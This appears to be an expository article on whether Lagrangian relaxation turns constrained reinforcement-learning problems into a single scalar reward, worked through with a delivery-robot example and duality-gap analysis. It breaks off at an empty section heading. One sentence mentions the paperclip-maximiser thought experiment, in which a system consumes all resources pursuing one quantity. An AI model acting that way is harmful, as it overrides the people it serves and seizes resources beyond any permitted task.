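# Whether Lagrangian Relaxation Reduces Constrained Objectives to a Scalar Reward

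## The constrained problem and what would count as reducing it to a reward

Lagrangian relaxation is a technique from mathematical optimisation that replaces a limit on some quantity with a penalty. It subtracts a fixed amount from the objective for each unit of that quantity, and the decision-maker then maximises what remains. The technique is appealing in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Many goals come with limits, and a penalty seems to turn each of these goals into a problem with one number to maximise.

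Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives examples of goals that involve several objectives. A government wants to slow the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive, and the software of a self-driving car has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort. He thinks the problems people want to solve are usually easiest to specify this way. That leaves open whether such a goal could also be written as a single reward. If it could, Lagrangian relaxation looks like the way to do it.

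### A Markov decision process with a budget

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, collects a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action. The rule may use the whole history so far; a stationary policy looks only at the current state, and a deterministic policy never randomizes. The measure of a policy is its expected return,

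$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The expectation averages over everything random: the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own coin tosses.

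An MDP therefore assigns one number to every policy, and solving it means finding a policy with the highest number. Szepesvári notes that an MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal for every distribution of starting states.

A constrained MDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$ that the agent runs up alongside the reward. The expected total cost $J_c(\pi)$ follows the same formula with $c$ in place of $r$. In the form that *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safe exploration, sets out, the problem is

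$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

where $d$ is the budget, the highest expected cost that the constraint allows. A policy that stays within the budget is feasible. If there are several costs, each has its own budget and a feasible policy has to respect them all. (Authors differ on signs. Szepesvári writes each constraint as a floor, "at least $\theta$", on an extra reward. Taking the negative of that reward as the cost, and $-\theta$ as the budget, turns his version into this one.)

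The constraint applies to an expectation, so the average damage over many runs must stay within the limit, but any single run can exceed it. Feasible policies are ranked by reward alone, so a policy that causes no damage ranks below one that sits exactly on the limit and earns slightly more reward.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot can go fast or slow on each trip. Going fast earns a reward of 10 and causes 1 unit of damage in expectation, while going slow earns 6 and causes no damage. The robot's owner allows an average damage of at most 0.25 per trip. One trip doesn't affect the next, so one state is enough to model the problem, and a stationary policy is determined by $p$, the probability of going fast. The average reward per trip is then $10p+6(1-p)$, and the average damage is $p$.

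The owner's limit is an average per trip, whereas the formulas above use discounted totals. For a policy that uses the same $p$ on every trip, multiplying the discounted total by $1-\gamma$ gives the average. With $\gamma=0.9$, a limit of 0.25 per trip corresponds to a budget of 2.5 on the discounted total. The model also includes only expected damage, which is 1 whether a fast trip scratches a wall every time or destroys something worth 100 units once in a hundred trips.

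### From a limit to a weight

The Lagrangian brings the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, a weight at which the agent pays for cost in units of reward:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

A policy over budget loses $\lambda$ for each unit of excess, and a policy under budget gains at the same rate. Since sums and expectations are linear, $J_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)$ is itself the expected return of a single reward,

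$$r_\lambda(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,c(s,a),$$

the weighted reward. The leftover term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy. It shifts the value of the Lagrangian without affecting which policy comes out on top.

For the robot, the weighted reward looks like this:

| Action | Reward | Expected damage | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | $10-\lambda$ |
| Slow | 6 | 0 | 6 |

A weight of 1 makes a fast trip worth 9 and a weight of 10 makes it worth nothing, while a slow trip stays at 6 whatever the weight. Per trip, the Lagrangian of a policy that goes fast with probability $p$ is

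$$10p+6(1-p)-\lambda\,(p-0.25).$$

The owner's figure of 0.25 appears here but not in the table. The budget can affect the weighted reward only through the choice of $\lambda$.

So a good deal depends on how that choice happens, and in particular on whether the policy or the multiplier comes first. Suppose the policy comes first and $\lambda$ then takes whatever value makes the Lagrangian smallest. If the policy is over budget, ever larger values of $\lambda$ drive the Lagrangian down without limit. If the policy is feasible, the smallest value occurs at $\lambda=0$, where the Lagrangian is simply $J_r(\pi)$. Maximising over policies under this rule,

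$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,L(\pi,\lambda),$$

is the constrained problem over again: infeasible policies score minus infinity and feasible ones score their reward. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly calls it an "equivalent unconstrained problem". The equivalence is real, but it doesn't yet supply a reward. The multiplier reacts to the policy, so the agent has no fixed reward function to maximise.

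Putting the multiplier first gives the dual problem,

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\pi\,L(\pi,\lambda).$$

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that for any fixed $\lambda$ the inner step is now an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a scalar reward, so standard methods apply. The multiplier that solves the dual problem, $\lambda^*$, is the natural candidate for the weight on $c$, which makes $r-\lambda^*c$ the natural candidate for the single reward behind the constrained goal. Szepesvári explains the appeal of this idea, which is that the optimal multipliers would act as conversion factors that merge several rewards into one. However, swapping the order of max and min can change the optimal value, and the difference is the duality gap.

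Recent papers describe what this procedure achieves in ways that don't obviously agree. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) trains on this weighted reward while adjusting $\lambda$ in parallel, and claims that with unlimited data the method is sure to converge to the optimal policy because constrained MDPs have a zero duality gap. A zero duality gap is a fact about the optimal value, so a conclusion about the policy needs a further argument. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026) applies the same relaxation to a controller that decides which of several language-model agents to call, with a usage budget for each. Its multipliers are tunable settings, and raising an agent's multiplier makes the controller call that agent less often. The paper presents the penalised objective as a well-founded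 surrogate that is "not strictly equivalent" to the constrained problem.

These statements needn't contradict each other. The max-min problem above has no fixed weight, the dual problem produces a particular weight, and an engineer who sets a penalty by hand may choose a different one. All three are called Lagrangian relaxation, so a claim of equivalence can be true of one version and false of another.

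### The dispute over scalar reward

Whether a penalty can replace a constraint matters beyond engineering because it bears on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The hypothesis holds that every goal or purpose can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why this matters for AI. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If his definition and Sutton's hypothesis are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

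Researchers often take the hypothesis for granted. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, remark that people often assume reward can express whatever they want, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's dogmas. Szepesvári finds two readings of it. The looser reading is advice that research will progress fastest, at the present stage, if people concentrate on single-objective problems. The narrower reading is a literal claim that a single reward function suffices for any problem anyone might want an agent to solve. He writes that constrained MDPs go directly against the narrower reading unless their several objectives can be re-expressed as one.

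*Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) made a bolder proposal, that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this proposal about intelligence from Sutton's earlier hypothesis about goals. *Reward is Enough* also addressed the worry about multiple objectives, saying that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", along with different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes this passage and disputes it.

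They prefer the scalar form because it is general. They grant that a separate formulation for multi-objective learning or risk-sensitive goals may suit a particular application, but they argue that a solution to a specialised problem usually doesn't generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem also covers every special case. They also think that a very simple reward can produce complicated abilities if the environment is rich enough. An agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually found a pebble-collecting business.

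The remark about weighted combinations is true if the robot's owner knows how many deliveries a unit of damage is worth to her. She can then subtract the damage at that rate and doesn't need a budget. People tend to write down a constraint when they don't know such an exchange rate or don't believe there is one. Lagrangian relaxation is meant to supply the missing rate by computing it from the limit, so the defence of scalar reward, applied to constraints, depends heavily on what the computed rate can do.

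Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar reward may not be adequate for an agent to maximise its true utility, meaning whatever measure captures the trade-off it is supposed to make. They accept that a linear weighting always produces a scalar, but object that it restricts which solutions the agent can find. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the better of the two lopsided policies always scores at least 5 and the balanced one always scores 4. No weights will select the balanced policy, although someone who wants at least 3 on each objective would choose it from the three. In multi-objective terms, it lies in a concave region of the Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without giving up some of another. It is less clear how much this objection applies to a constrained MDP, because a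 policy there may randomize, and a coin toss between the lopsided policies averages (5, 5).

They also point to lexicographic preferences, where any gain on one objective, however small, outweighs any gain on another. No scalar can represent such preferences. The robot owner's preferences aren't quite lexicographic, because she puts damage first only until the average is down to 0.25, and then cares only about deliveries. Like a lexicographic ordering, a budget has no stated exchange rate, but that doesn't yet prove that no exchange rate would work.

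The two sides disagree about which problem is the general one. Vamplew and colleagues observe that a scalar reward is a vector reward with one component, so a method built for vectors also handles scalars, while a method built for scalars needn't handle vectors. Szepesvári similarly observes that constrained MDPs include every ordinary MDP as the case with no constraints, but he then asks whether the larger class adds much. Inclusion alone can't answer that, because the larger class would add nothing of substance if every constrained problem had a faithful translation into an ordinary one.

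The remaining arguments in *Scalar reward is not enough* are practical, and would hold even if the translation were perfect. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can learn about all of them at once and adapt quickly when priorities change. If the robot's owner lowered her limit from 0.25 to 0.1, a learner with separate records of deliveries and damage would already have much of what it needed, unlike one that had only seen merged numbers. Separate objectives also help people investigate an accident, since they can ask which trade-off the system made and what a different one would have led to. Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety, and think the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system consumes all available resources in pursuit of one simple quantity. They do agree that a scalar reward is enough for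 abilities such as imitation, or knowledge and learning, and that a scalar-reward agent could in theory develop multi-objective capabilities by modifying its own internal structure.

### Four claims under one name

Some later authors have tried to settle the matter by proof. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, argue that no scalar reward of the usual kind can express certain natural classes of task, including multi-objective tasks. Bowling and colleagues look for the exact conditions on goals under which the reward hypothesis holds. Both approaches depend on first deciding what it means for a reward to "express" a goal. Saying that a constrained goal reduces to a reward can mean at least four different things.

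1. The weighted problem has the same optimal value. For the robot, there is a multiplier at which the largest attainable Lagrangian equals the best average reward that any policy can earn within the damage limit.
2. Maximising the weighted reward yields an optimal constrained policy. The owner picks the right $\lambda$, hands an optimiser the rewards $10-\lambda$ and 6, and gets back a policy that keeps to the limit and earns as much as any policy can that does. If several policies tie for the highest weighted reward, each of them has to pass this test, since the optimiser may return any one of them.
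3. Some reward ranks all policies as the constrained goal does. The reward may have any form and needn't be a weighted sum of the original reward and the cost. But it has to get every comparison right, including comparisons between two policies that are both far from the best.
4. An algorithm that only ever maximises scalar rewards can solve the constrained problem. It may run many times, with a different $\lambda$ each time, so long as every run is an ordinary reward-maximisation problem.

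The owner could learn from equality of values how much her robot can earn without learning how it should drive. An engineer who adds a penalty to a reward and trains on the sum most likely has in mind the claim about the selected policy. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel and colleagues studied a similar requirement, in which a designer marks out a set of acceptable policies, and distinguished it from the requirement that a reward reproduce an ordering over policies.

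Bowling and colleagues use the demand about ranking as their formal version of the reward hypothesis, under which one policy should be at least as good as another under the goal exactly when it is at least as good under the reward. For a constrained problem, this requires ranking the policies that break the constraint, which the problem leaves open. A robot that always goes fast and one that goes fast on half its trips both break the limit of 0.25, and the instruction to maximise reward within the limit doesn't determine which is worse. According to Szepesvári, Roijers and colleagues make a stricter demand in a survey. They combine each policy's several values into one number with a fixed function, then require an ordinary MDP, with the same states and actions, in which every policy's value equals that number. Szepesvári considers this a rather specific interpretation of the hypothesis.

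The claim about algorithms is closest to Szepesvári's looser reading, which gives priority to single-objective methods because they may prove useful elsewhere. Even if this claim is right, it is debatable whether the literal hypothesis is too. The learner would receive a scalar at each moment, as Sutton's wording requires. But something outside the learner would still have to measure the cost separately, compare it with the budget and change the weight, so Vamplew and colleagues could fairly argue that this outside part still uses a vector of objectives.

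The strength of a reduction also depends on what information the reward can use. Bowling and colleagues call a reward Markov only if the agent can compute it from its most immediate experience, and they show that a reward that can depend on the whole history can express a wider range of preferences. So a reduction that keeps the robot's original state and actions is a stronger result than one that first adds a running record of past damage to the state.

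## Checking that the weighted problem has the same optimal value

The delivery robot's problem is small enough to solve by hand. The robot earns more when it goes fast, but its owner allows an average damage of only 0.25 per trip, so it does best by going fast on a quarter of its trips. It then earns an average of $10\times 0.25+6\times 0.75=7$ per trip.

In the dual problem the multiplier comes first. For a fixed $\lambda$ the robot does best with whichever action has the larger weighted reward, so the largest attainable Lagrangian is

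$$g(\lambda)=\max(10-\lambda,\;6)+0.25\,\lambda .$$

While $\lambda$ is below 4, fast trips are worth more and the dual function is $g(\lambda)=10-0.75\lambda$, which falls as $\lambda$ grows. Above 4, slow trips are worth more and $g(\lambda)=6+0.25\lambda$, which rises. The minimum is at $\lambda^*=4$, where $g$ equals 7. The constrained problem has the same optimal value, so the duality gap is zero.

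One half of this agreement is weak duality, which holds for any constrained maximisation problem. A feasible policy's cost is at most the budget, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward for any nonnegative multiplier. The dual function is therefore never below the constrained optimum, and every such multiplier gives the owner an upper bound on the reward her robot can earn within the budget. The bound is 7.75 at $\lambda=3$ and 7.25 at $\lambda=5$. The other half is strong duality, which means that some multiplier lowers the bound to the constrained optimum. This needs a separate argument, and the standard one relies on convexity.

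### Two ways to be halfway between policies

The textbook case for strong duality is a concave objective over a convex set. Roughly, this means that any two candidates must have a candidate halfway between them that scores at least their average. Policies don't meet this condition if "halfway" means averaging their action probabilities.

Suppose a route has two junctions, and the robot earns a bonus only if it turns left at both. A right turn at the first junction takes it straight home. A policy that always turns left earns the bonus every time, and one that always turns right never does, so the average of their success rates is 1/2. But the policy halfway between them, which turns left with probability 1/2 at each junction, earns the bonus only 1/4 of the time.

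The robot could instead toss one coin at the depot and follow one of the two policies for the whole route. It would then earn the bonus half the time. It can get the same result without remembering the coin toss by turning left with probability 1/2 at the first junction and always turning left at the second, because only the always-left policy reaches the second junction. So a stationary policy with the average score exists, but finding it requires tracking how often each policy takes each action in each state.

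### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The occupancy measure of a policy records exactly that. For a discounted problem it is

$$x_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr{}_{\!\pi}(s_t=s,\;a_t=a),$$

the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. Collecting terms in the formula for expected return gives

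$$(1-\gamma)\,J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

and the same holds for cost. Reward and cost, which depend on the action probabilities in a complicated way, are plain weighted sums of the occupancy measure.

Not every table of shares belongs to a policy. The time spent in a state has to match the time that flows into it, either because the agent starts there or because it arrives from somewhere else. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of starting states and $P$ the transition probabilities, and let $u$ and $b$ run over every state and action that might come just before. The condition is then

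$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{u,b}P(s\mid u,b)\,x(u,b)=\sum_a x(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

Szepesvári goes through the proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Every policy's table satisfies these equations, even if the policy uses the whole history. Conversely, every non-negative table that satisfies them belongs to a stationary policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$ and can do anything in states it never visits. Policies with memory therefore produce no tables that stationary policies can't. For the two junctions, this formula gives the policy found above, with probability 1/2 at the first and probability 1 at the second.

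With finitely many states and actions, the attainable occupancy measures are the solutions to a finite set of linear equations and inequalities. They form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A polytope is convex, so the average of two attainable occupancy measures is also attainable. In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum study the reverse problem of splitting a randomized policy's occupancy measure into a weighted average of those of simpler policies.

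The constrained problem now reads

$$\max_x\;\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,d,$$

with $x$ anywhere in the polytope. The objective and all the conditions are linear, so this is a linear program. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs is a standard reference for this formulation. A linear program with a finite optimum always has the same optimal value as its dual. If one attaches a multiplier to the budget alone and leaves the flow equations in place, the dual is the problem of minimising $g(\lambda)$ from before, up to the factor $1-\gamma$. The gap is zero because the problem was linear all along, in variables other than the ones the designer started with.

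The linear program is also useful because standard solvers handle it in time that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. An optimal policy also needs little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. The robot has one constraint and uses two actions in its only state, so it reaches this maximum.

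In a constrained MDP, unlike an ordinary one, the starting distribution $\mu$ can change which policy is best. Szepesvári gives a two-state example in which only the first step counts and the agent starts on the left with probability $\beta$ and on the right with probability $1-\beta$. Moving from left to right gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, staying on the left gives zero for both, and being on the right gives a reward of 1 and a cost of $-1$. With a budget of zero and $\beta$ above a half, the best policy stays on the left with probability $(2\beta-1)/\beta$. This probability is a third when $\beta=0.6$ and three quarters when $\beta=0.8$, so a policy that is optimal for one starting distribution can exceed the budget or earn less reward than the budget allows under another.

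### Optimal value as a function of the budget

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove the result for continuous states and actions, where the program has infinitely many variables. They consider how the optimal value changes with the budget, which also makes it easier to see how the result could fail.

Let $V(b)$ be the highest reward that any policy can earn with budget $b$. For the robot, per trip, $V(b)=6+4b$ for budgets between 0 and 1, and $V(b)=10$ above that. For any two budgets, we can average the occupancy measures of their optimal policies. Some policy has this average as its occupancy measure, so it earns the average of the two rewards and uses at most the average of the two budgets. $V$ at the average budget is therefore at least the average of the two values, so $V$ is concave.

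Grouping policies by their cost turns the dual function into

$$g(\lambda)=\max_b\,\big[V(b)-\lambda\,(b-d)\big].$$

On a plot of $V$ against the budget, $g(\lambda)$ is the height at $d$ of the line with slope $\lambda$ that rests on the graph from above. The dual problem is to choose the slope that minimizes this height. If $V$ is concave, a tangent at $d$ touches the graph there, so the minimum height is $V(d)$. If $V$ had a dent at $d$, every line resting on the graph would pass above the dent, and the smallest vertical distance at $d$ between such a line and the graph would be the duality gap.

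The picture also shows that $\lambda^*$ is the slope of $V$ at the budget. For the robot, this slope is 4, so raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.35 would earn the owner an extra 0.4 per trip.

Apart from the continuous setting, the theorem has two conditions. All rewards and costs must be bounded, and some policy must keep every expected cost strictly below its budget (Slater's condition). The set-up also uses the same discount factor for rewards and costs. If the discount factors differed, the same policy would have a different occupancy measure for each. According to Szepesvári, Eugene Feinberg proved that with enough constraints, each with its own discount factor, deciding whether any stationary policy is feasible is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

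In practice a neural network usually produces the action probabilities, and training searches only the policies that the network can represent. Paternain and colleagues call a family of policies $\epsilon$-universal if, for any policy whatever, some member has action probabilities that differ from it by at most $\epsilon$ in total in every state. Small errors like these could build up over a long run, but they show that the occupancy measures differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Write $V^*$ for the constrained optimum over all policies, $D_\theta$ for the dual optimum over the network's policies, and $B_r$ and $B_c$ for the largest sizes of reward and cost. Then

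$$V^*\;\ge\;D_\theta\;\ge\;V^*-\big(B_r+\lambda_\epsilon B_c\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda_\epsilon$ belongs to a slightly tighter budget, lowered by $B_c\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A designer can aim for the tighter budget, so that the network's imprecision can't break the real one. Each unit of tightening costs at most $\lambda_\epsilon$ in reward, and the imprecision itself costs the $B_r$ part. (The formula as it stands fits values measured as averages per step. Paternain and colleagues print it for discounted totals, where their own result on occupancy measures would bring in another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.)

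The bound can be very loose. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, it allows the robot to lose up to $(10+4)\times 0.1=1.4$ of its 7 per trip. The true loss is at most 0.04, because one trip doesn't affect the next, so errors can't build up. If no policy can meet the tightened budget, $\lambda_\epsilon$ is infinite and the bound gives no information.

Paternain and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an agent on a grid had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shorter route used the unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The measured gap vanished when the researchers maximised the weighted reward exactly at each step, and shrank more slowly when they took a single policy-gradient step instead. They then forced the policy to treat groups of neighbouring cells alike, and the gap grew as the groups got larger, until the agent could no longer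 learn a successful route.

They concede that most networks in use aren't universal in the required sense, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network can't easily represent a robot that drives either fast or slowly but never at a middling speed. So for many trained systems, the theorem gives reason to expect a small gap but doesn't guarantee one.

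### How large the multiplier can be

A strictly feasible policy also limits the size of $\lambda^*$. Let $\pi_0$ be such a policy, with margin $m=d-J_c(\pi_0)>0$. When the gap is zero, the constrained optimum equals the largest Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, which is at least the Lagrangian of $\pi_0$:

$$V^*=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda^*)\;\ge\;J_r(\pi_0)+\lambda^*m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\lambda^*\le\frac{V^*-J_r(\pi_0)}{m}.$$

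If the robot always goes slow, it earns 6 and stays 0.25 below the limit. The bound is then $(7-6)/0.25=4$, which equals $\lambda^*$ because always going slow maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$. A safe policy that doesn't maximise it gives a looser bound. For example, a robot that never leaves the depot earns nothing and causes no damage, which shows only that $\lambda^*$ is at most $7/0.25=28$.

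The bound depends on $V^*$, which is unknown in advance, but any upper limit on $V^*$ can be used instead. The owner knows that her robot can't earn more than 10 per trip, so the slow policy gives a bound of $(10-6)/0.25=16$. She can then search for the multiplier between 0 and 16. The bound grows as the margin shrinks, so a budget that policies can only just meet may require a very large penalty.

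### When the agent may not randomize

The gap is zero only because the rule can choose between fast and slow at random. Suppose the owner insists on a fixed rule, always fast or always slow. Always going fast causes four times the permitted damage, so the best feasible rule is to always go slow, which earns 6. The dual function doesn't change, because for a fixed $\lambda$ a single action was already a best response. Its minimum is still 7, so the gap is 1.

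On the graph, $V$ now stays at 6 until the budget reaches 1, then jumps to 10. The line that touches $V$ at budgets of 0 and 1 has slope 4, so at a budget of 0.25 its height is 7, while $V$ is still 6. The gap is larger with a limit of 0.99, where the dual value is 9.96 and the best fixed rule still earns 6, a difference of 3.96. Szepesvári makes the general point that a ban on randomizing can lower the optimal value by as much as the difference between the best policy and the worst.

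People have reasons for such a ban. In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that deterministic policies are easier to predict and implement, and help multiple agents coordinate. Szepesvári mentions a website that rolls dice to choose what each customer sees. He thinks a carefully controlled random-number generator would make the choices reproducible, but that accountability and explanation would still be a problem.

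Without randomization, the problem also becomes much harder to compute. In 2000 Feinberg's *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* established that finding an optimal deterministic policy for a discounted problem with constraints is NP-hard. The proof connects it to a famous puzzle about a map of one-way roads: is there a round trip that visits every town exactly once? Szepesvári gives a short version. Make each town a state and each road an action, and pay a reward of 1 whenever the agent leaves its home town. A deterministic stationary policy that gets back home every $m$ steps earns

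$$1+\gamma^m+\gamma^{2m}+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^m}.$$

With $N$ towns, two constraints together force the total to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$. A deterministic policy can meet them only if it takes exactly $N$ steps to get home. Because it always takes the same road out of a given town, it must visit every town once. A fast way of finding feasible deterministic policies would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. If the agent may randomize, the same two constraints can simply be added to a linear program.

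McMahan (2024) gives a polynomial-time approximation algorithm for problems with one constraint, which can be on expected cost or certain other kinds of cost. The algorithm finds a deterministic policy that stays within budget and comes as close to the optimum as desired. He describes the question as having been open for nearly 25 years. With two or more constraints, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) therefore allows the cost to exceed the budget by a chosen small amount, and obtains a policy that earns at least the true optimum for any fixed number of constraints.

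The 2025 method doesn't use multipliers. It adds the remaining budget to the state, and at each step the agent chooses an action and a share of the budget for every state it might reach next. The expected cost from then on has to fit within those shares. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP. There are so many ways to divide the budget that a single step of the calculation is as hard as the knapsack problem (choosing which items to pack under a weight limit), but rounding the amounts makes it manageable.

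A count of past trips can partly replace a coin flip. If the robot has four trips and a total damage limit of 1, it can go fast on the first and slow on the other three, earning 28, or 7 per trip. This policy is deterministic and has no gap, but its choice depends on the trip number, which the original one-state model does not include.

### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

Everything so far assumes that the designer knows how the environment responds to each action. In a robust constrained MDP, the transition probabilities can lie anywhere within a given range. A policy's score is its worst-case reward over that range, and the policy must also meet the constraint in the worst case. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) construct a robust constrained MDP with a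 positive duality gap.

It has two states, which we can call home and away, and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at home, and the constraint sets a minimum for the discounted total of steps away (a cost of $-1$ per step away turns this minimum into a budget). At home, one action always keeps the agent there. The other keeps it there with probability $p$ and otherwise sends it away for one step, and $p$ can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75.

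Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22, but they compute it for a floor of 1, which no policy can reach because the most any policy can guarantee is 2/9. With an attainable floor of 0.1, their formulas give a constrained optimum of about 1.727 and a dual optimum of about 1.755. The gap is then about 0.027, which is still positive, so their main claim holds.

The gap arises because the two worst cases differ. The worst case for reward is $p=0.25$, which sends the agent away often, and the worst case for the floor is $p=0.75$, which keeps it at home, so one policy has two relevant occupancy measures. Suppose the agent chooses randomly once at the start, with probability 0.45 of always taking the risky action and probability 0.55 of never taking it. It meets the floor of 0.1 exactly and earns 1.755 in the worst case, which matches the dual optimum. In an ordinary MDP, a stationary policy could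 imitate this random choice. Here, a stationary policy would have to take the risky action with probability 0.42 if $p$ is 0.75 but 0.37 if $p$ is 0.25, and the agent doesn't know which value holds.

Zhang and colleagues in effect allowed the initial coin toss in 2024, restoring strong duality by letting the agent draw a deterministic policy at random at the start of each episode. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem, since under the classical definition the goal is to find the best policy that randomizes as it goes. Their objection seems fair as a point about definitions, but a designer who can accept the coin toss may prefer the changed problem because it yields slightly more reward in this example. Ma and colleagues also note that a positive gap doesn't by itself prevent an algorithm that adjusts the policy and multiplier together from converging to the optimum.

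The literature on robustness also uses "strong duality" to mean that the policy and the worst-case transition probabilities can be chosen in either order without changing the optimal value. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves this for problems without constraints, provided the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest, as it is in the example of Ma and colleagues. In that example, the order of the policy and the transition probabilities therefore doesn't matter when there is a single reward, but the order of the policy and the multiplier does matter once there is a constraint.

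### When no policy has room to spare

Suppose the owner lowers her limit to zero. The robot can comply by always going slow, but no policy stays strictly below the limit. The dual function becomes $\max(10-\lambda,6)$, and its minimum is 6, which is again the constrained optimum. For a finite MDP, the linear program guarantees this equality even when no policy is strictly feasible. But the optimal multipliers are no longer bounded, since every $\lambda \geq 4$ solves the dual problem.

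With continuous actions there may be no optimal multiplier at all. Let the robot choose an extra speed $v$ between 0 and 1, with reward $v$ and damage $v^2$, and keep the limit at zero. The only feasible choice is $v=0$, so the constrained optimum is 0. For a multiplier of at least 1/2, the best response is $v=1/(2\lambda)$ and the dual function equals $1/(4\lambda)$. It comes as close to 0 as one likes without ever reaching it. A slight increase in speed does so little damage at first that no finite penalty deters it completely. (If the limit is one that no policy can meet, the multiplier grows without bound.)

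### What the owner can do with equal values

Because the gap is zero, the ceilings from weak duality can be made arbitrarily tight. Suppose the owner has a policy that keeps to her limit and earns 6.9, and she evaluates the dual function at $\lambda=5$. The ceiling is 7.25, so no feasible policy can beat hers by more than 0.35, and she can conclude this without knowing the optimal policy. A better multiplier could lower this bound to 0.1, her policy's true shortfall. If her policies had to be deterministic, the ceiling would never fall below 7, and she couldn't rule out an improvement of 1 on the best deterministic policy, although none exists.

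The constrained optimum equals the optimal value of the full Lagrangian, which includes the term $\lambda d$. At $\lambda^*=4$, the weighted reward alone has an optimal value of 6, and $\lambda d$ adds $4\times 0.25=1$ to give the constrained optimum of 7. The limit can't be recovered from the multiplier, because $\lambda^*$ is 4 for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. An owner who allows damage on a tenth of trips would therefore give the robot the same weighted reward as an owner who allows it on nine tenths.

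Paternain and colleagues write that, without a duality gap, solving the dual problem yields the solution of the constrained one. Their theorem shows only that the two problems have the same optimal value. At $\lambda^*$ a fast trip and a slow trip are both worth 6, so any mix of the two maximises the weighted reward, whereas the constrained solution goes fast on exactly a quarter of trips.

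## Checking that the weighted reward selects the right policy

The policy that the delivery robot learns from the weighted reward changes rather abruptly as $\lambda$ varies.

| Multiplier | Policies that maximise the weighted reward | Average reward | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Always fast | 10 | 1 |
| Exactly 4 | Every policy | 6 to 10 | 0 to 1 |
| Above 4 | Always slow | 6 | 0 |

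The owner wants the robot to go fast on a quarter of its trips, which earns 7, but no value of the multiplier $\lambda$ makes this the only optimal policy. The optimal policy does 1 unit of damage when $\lambda$ is below 4 and none when it is above 4. At exactly 4, all mixes of fast and slow trips tie, so an optimiser may return any of them, including always going fast, which does four times the damage the owner allows.

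### One maximiser among many

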